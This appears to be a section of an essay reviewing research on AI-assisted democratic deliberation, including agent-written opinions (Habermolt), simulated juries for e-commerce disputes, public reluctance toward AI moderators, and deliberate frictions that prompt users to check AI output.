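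An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It checks regularly for new deliberations and joins those for which it estimates it has enough information. In each one, it writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method uses the agents' rankings to select the winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

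The agents wrote similar opinions, especially when they worked only from their notes. Low and colleagues measured similarity within each deliberation on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions written from notes alone scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. This suggests the opinions partly reflected the language model's usual output on a subject instead of the users' views. The evidence is limited, because only 33 of the opinions followed an interview, and the people who agreed to one may have differed from the rest.

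Combining the opinions involved a trade-off between representing them well and producing a statement that a policymaker could act on. The researchers compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two AI models as judges. Habermolt's statements represented the agents' opinions best, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 but represented the opinions less well. A platform would face the same trade-off, since nearly every agent might endorse "moderators should consider context", but a moderator can't apply it to a post.

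The most worrying finding is that few users revised their agents' opinions. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site itself and had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. When a user corrects an agent's notes, the change affects only what the agent writes in future. To correct its earlier opinions, the user has to find and edit each one, which takes more work the more the agent has written.

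Habermolt therefore saves attention partly because its users give the deliberation so little. Giving every user an agent would achieve two parts of the trilemma, mass participation and a kind of equality, but the people themselves would no longer be deliberating. They would have no occasion to change their minds unless they read what their agents had agreed to. Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort decisions while making participation appear broad.

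### Simulated jurors

Software can also predict a jury's verdict without representing any particular person. For *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 disputes between buyers and sellers from an e-commerce platform where 17 volunteers vote on each case. They say recruiting the volunteers usually takes several days, much longer than Taobao's juries needed.

Their system simulates 17 jurors with different personalities. Each juror identifies what the dispute is about, looks for the relevant details in the photographs and videos, compares the two sides' evidence and votes. The jurors then see some of the others' reasons and a summary of the discussion, and can change their votes over as many as three rounds. The researchers gave the jurors guidelines drawn from similar past cases instead of retraining the underlying language model on the verdicts.

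On 2,005 test cases, the simulated jury of 17 reached the same verdict as the human one 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for the best earlier court simulator. Sellers won 62.7 per cent of these cases, so a program that always sided with the seller would have been right nearly as often as the earlier simulator. The 14 volunteers who supplied the cases did better individually than the simulated jury, having voted with the final verdict 80.3 per cent of the time. Their figure is slightly inflated because each volunteer's vote counted towards the verdict. It also covers a larger set of cases.

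The simulated discussion improved accuracy only slightly. In tests on a separate set of cases, a single simulated juror that examined the evidence step by step was right 67.3 per cent of the time. Adding 16 more jurors and a discussion raised this to 70.2 per cent, and adding precedents raised it to 72.5 per cent. The full system was therefore about five points more accurate than the single juror, but it processed 17 times as much text. Simulating a discussion is also somewhat odd here, because the real jurors voted separately.

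The system is much cheaper than people. It processed about 620,000 tokens (word fragments) per case. At an illustrative price of €0.20 per million tokens, a verdict would cost about 12 cents, and the platform could put all 10,000 daily disputes before a simulated jury for about €1,250. If a human jury costs €20 and every departure from its verdict counts as a mistake, the simulated jury is cheaper overall whenever a mistake does less than about €73 of harm, which would include most small refunds.

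The system is much less suitable for cases that divide people. The simulated jurors were right more than 80 per cent of the time in the easiest disputes. In a group of cases that human jurors had decided by 11 votes to six, the simulated jurors were right only 37 per cent of the time before discussion. Discussion improved this by nine points, but they were still less accurate than a coin toss. A platform that refers disputed cases to people would therefore be wrong to replace those people with this system. Sun and colleagues used a small model from 2025, and newer models may do better.

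### Transparency, reluctance and consent

An AI mediator can make it harder to see how a group reached its conclusion. In the Habermas Machine, one model predicts what each member would like, and members can't easily tell whether its predictions are correct. Tessler and colleagues accept that this can undermine legitimacy. The predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English, who would then have less influence without knowing it. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members the predicted rankings so that they can correct them. The voting rule is public, though, so anyone can check how it combines the rankings.

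Some of this problem arises even without a language model. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) points out that once participants have proposed more ideas than anyone can read, an algorithm has to decide who sees which ones. If 10,000 users propose 3,000 rules about harassment and each user reads 50, even a good idea has little chance if the algorithm shows it to few people. Grossi argues that such platforms can be legitimate only if their designers define exactly what "inclusive" or "representative" means, so that others can examine the algorithm and dispute the definition. Human facilitators make a similar choice when they decide whom to call on, though they seldom have to write down the rule they use.

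People who lose a vote seem to care how the decision was made. Fulay and colleagues interviewed participants in their experiment on losers' consent and found that participants' willingness to go along with a decision depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it felt justified and transparent. One participant wanted to know how the AI had been programmed.

Others may refuse to take part at all. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 people in Germany to read descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments or checking facts. They randomly attributed each task to AI or to human moderators. When the description named human moderators, 47 per cent of responses expressed interest in taking part, compared with 40 per cent when it named AI. The share that expected a good deliberation fell from 57 to 48 per cent. They call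 this the "AI penalty". Of the 761 people who at least once showed no interest in an AI-run session, 45 per cent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) explains that such a penalty could arise even when the words are identical, because people also judge whether AI is an appropriate source. A better model might not remove that objection.

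Going by these answers, an organiser who needs 1,000 willing people would have to ask about 2,100 for a human-run deliberation and 2,500 for an AI-run one. The extra invitations are cheap, but people who saw greater risks in AI were more reluctant to take part, so an AI-run panel could end up with too many enthusiasts. That would be especially awkward if the panel had to decide whether the platform should use AI. Organisers could correct for this by selecting members partly on their attitude to AI. Involve's *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?* notes that assemblies sometimes already do this with views on climate change.

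The German participants only read about AI, whereas the people who used the Habermas Machine knew that an algorithm wrote the statements and still rated them well. Experience may therefore reduce the penalty, just as people in Honduras thought better of deliberation after taking part in it. But the Habermas Machine's users had already agreed to join a study, and the most reluctant people may never have the experience that would reassure them.

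A further objection to simulated juries is that even a correct prediction of what 17 users would decide is not a decision by those users. Similarly, a perfect election forecast would not make voting unnecessary, because winners get their right to govern from the vote. Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models at a distance from formal democratic decisions for a related reason. They think people get the benefits of deliberation, such as changing their minds and justifying themselves to others, only by deliberating themselves.

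A defender of simulated juries could reply that people can consent to the procedure. If a buyer and a seller both choose a simulated verdict on a €20 refund because they want an answer within minutes, it is hard to see who has been wronged. But the choice has to be real, and a platform that made people wait three weeks for a human jury would be pushing them towards the simulation. The platform would also need to keep some human juries, because without new human verdicts the simulation would go on following old precedents and nobody could measure whether it still matched what users think. Sending a random 1 per cent of cases to paid panels as a check would cost the €2,000 a day shown in the table, which is more than the simulation costs.

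The Habermas Machine's users never met or spoke to each other, which may be a loss that none of these measurements capture. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* responds to the machine by arguing that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of contact removes chances to build trust and empathy, and say it is an open question whether people need these in order to accept an agreement and carry it out. Trust and empathy probably matter less to strangers judging a post than to neighbours who have to live with the result.

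### Slowing people down on purpose

Ohren and colleagues tried slowing deliberation down. In 2024, as part of an EU-funded project, they held workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin to explore their idea of a democracy-in-the-loop. Participants used a purpose-built AI platform during discussions led by human facilitators. The organisers added "meaningful frictions", interruptions that slow people down and encourage them to question the AI's output. On the imaginary platform, for example, a panel might have to name one thing missing from an AI summary before it could vote.

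Software that works smoothly may discourage people from checking it. If an AI chooses the information and summarizes the arguments, participants can feel influential while losing control over what they discuss. Habermolt's users could correct their agents at any time but almost never did, which suggests that a right to object may not be enough.

Ohren and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for flexibility, contestability and democratic oversight as well as efficiency. Four workshops can show that such a process is feasible, reveal where people get confused or annoyed, and suggest frictions the designers would not have thought of. They cannot establish that friction improves decisions, because that would take a comparison with similar groups that used the same AI without interruptions. A researcher could make that comparison by planting errors in the AI's summaries, randomly assigning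 groups to work with or without the interruptions, and counting how many errors each group caught.

The cost of friction would also vary widely between designs. Five extra minutes for each member of the platform's 800 daily panels would take 333 hours a day and add about €5,300 to the daily bill of €16,000. An extra hour for all 99 members of an annual assembly would take 99 hours a year and cost less than €1,600 at the same wage.
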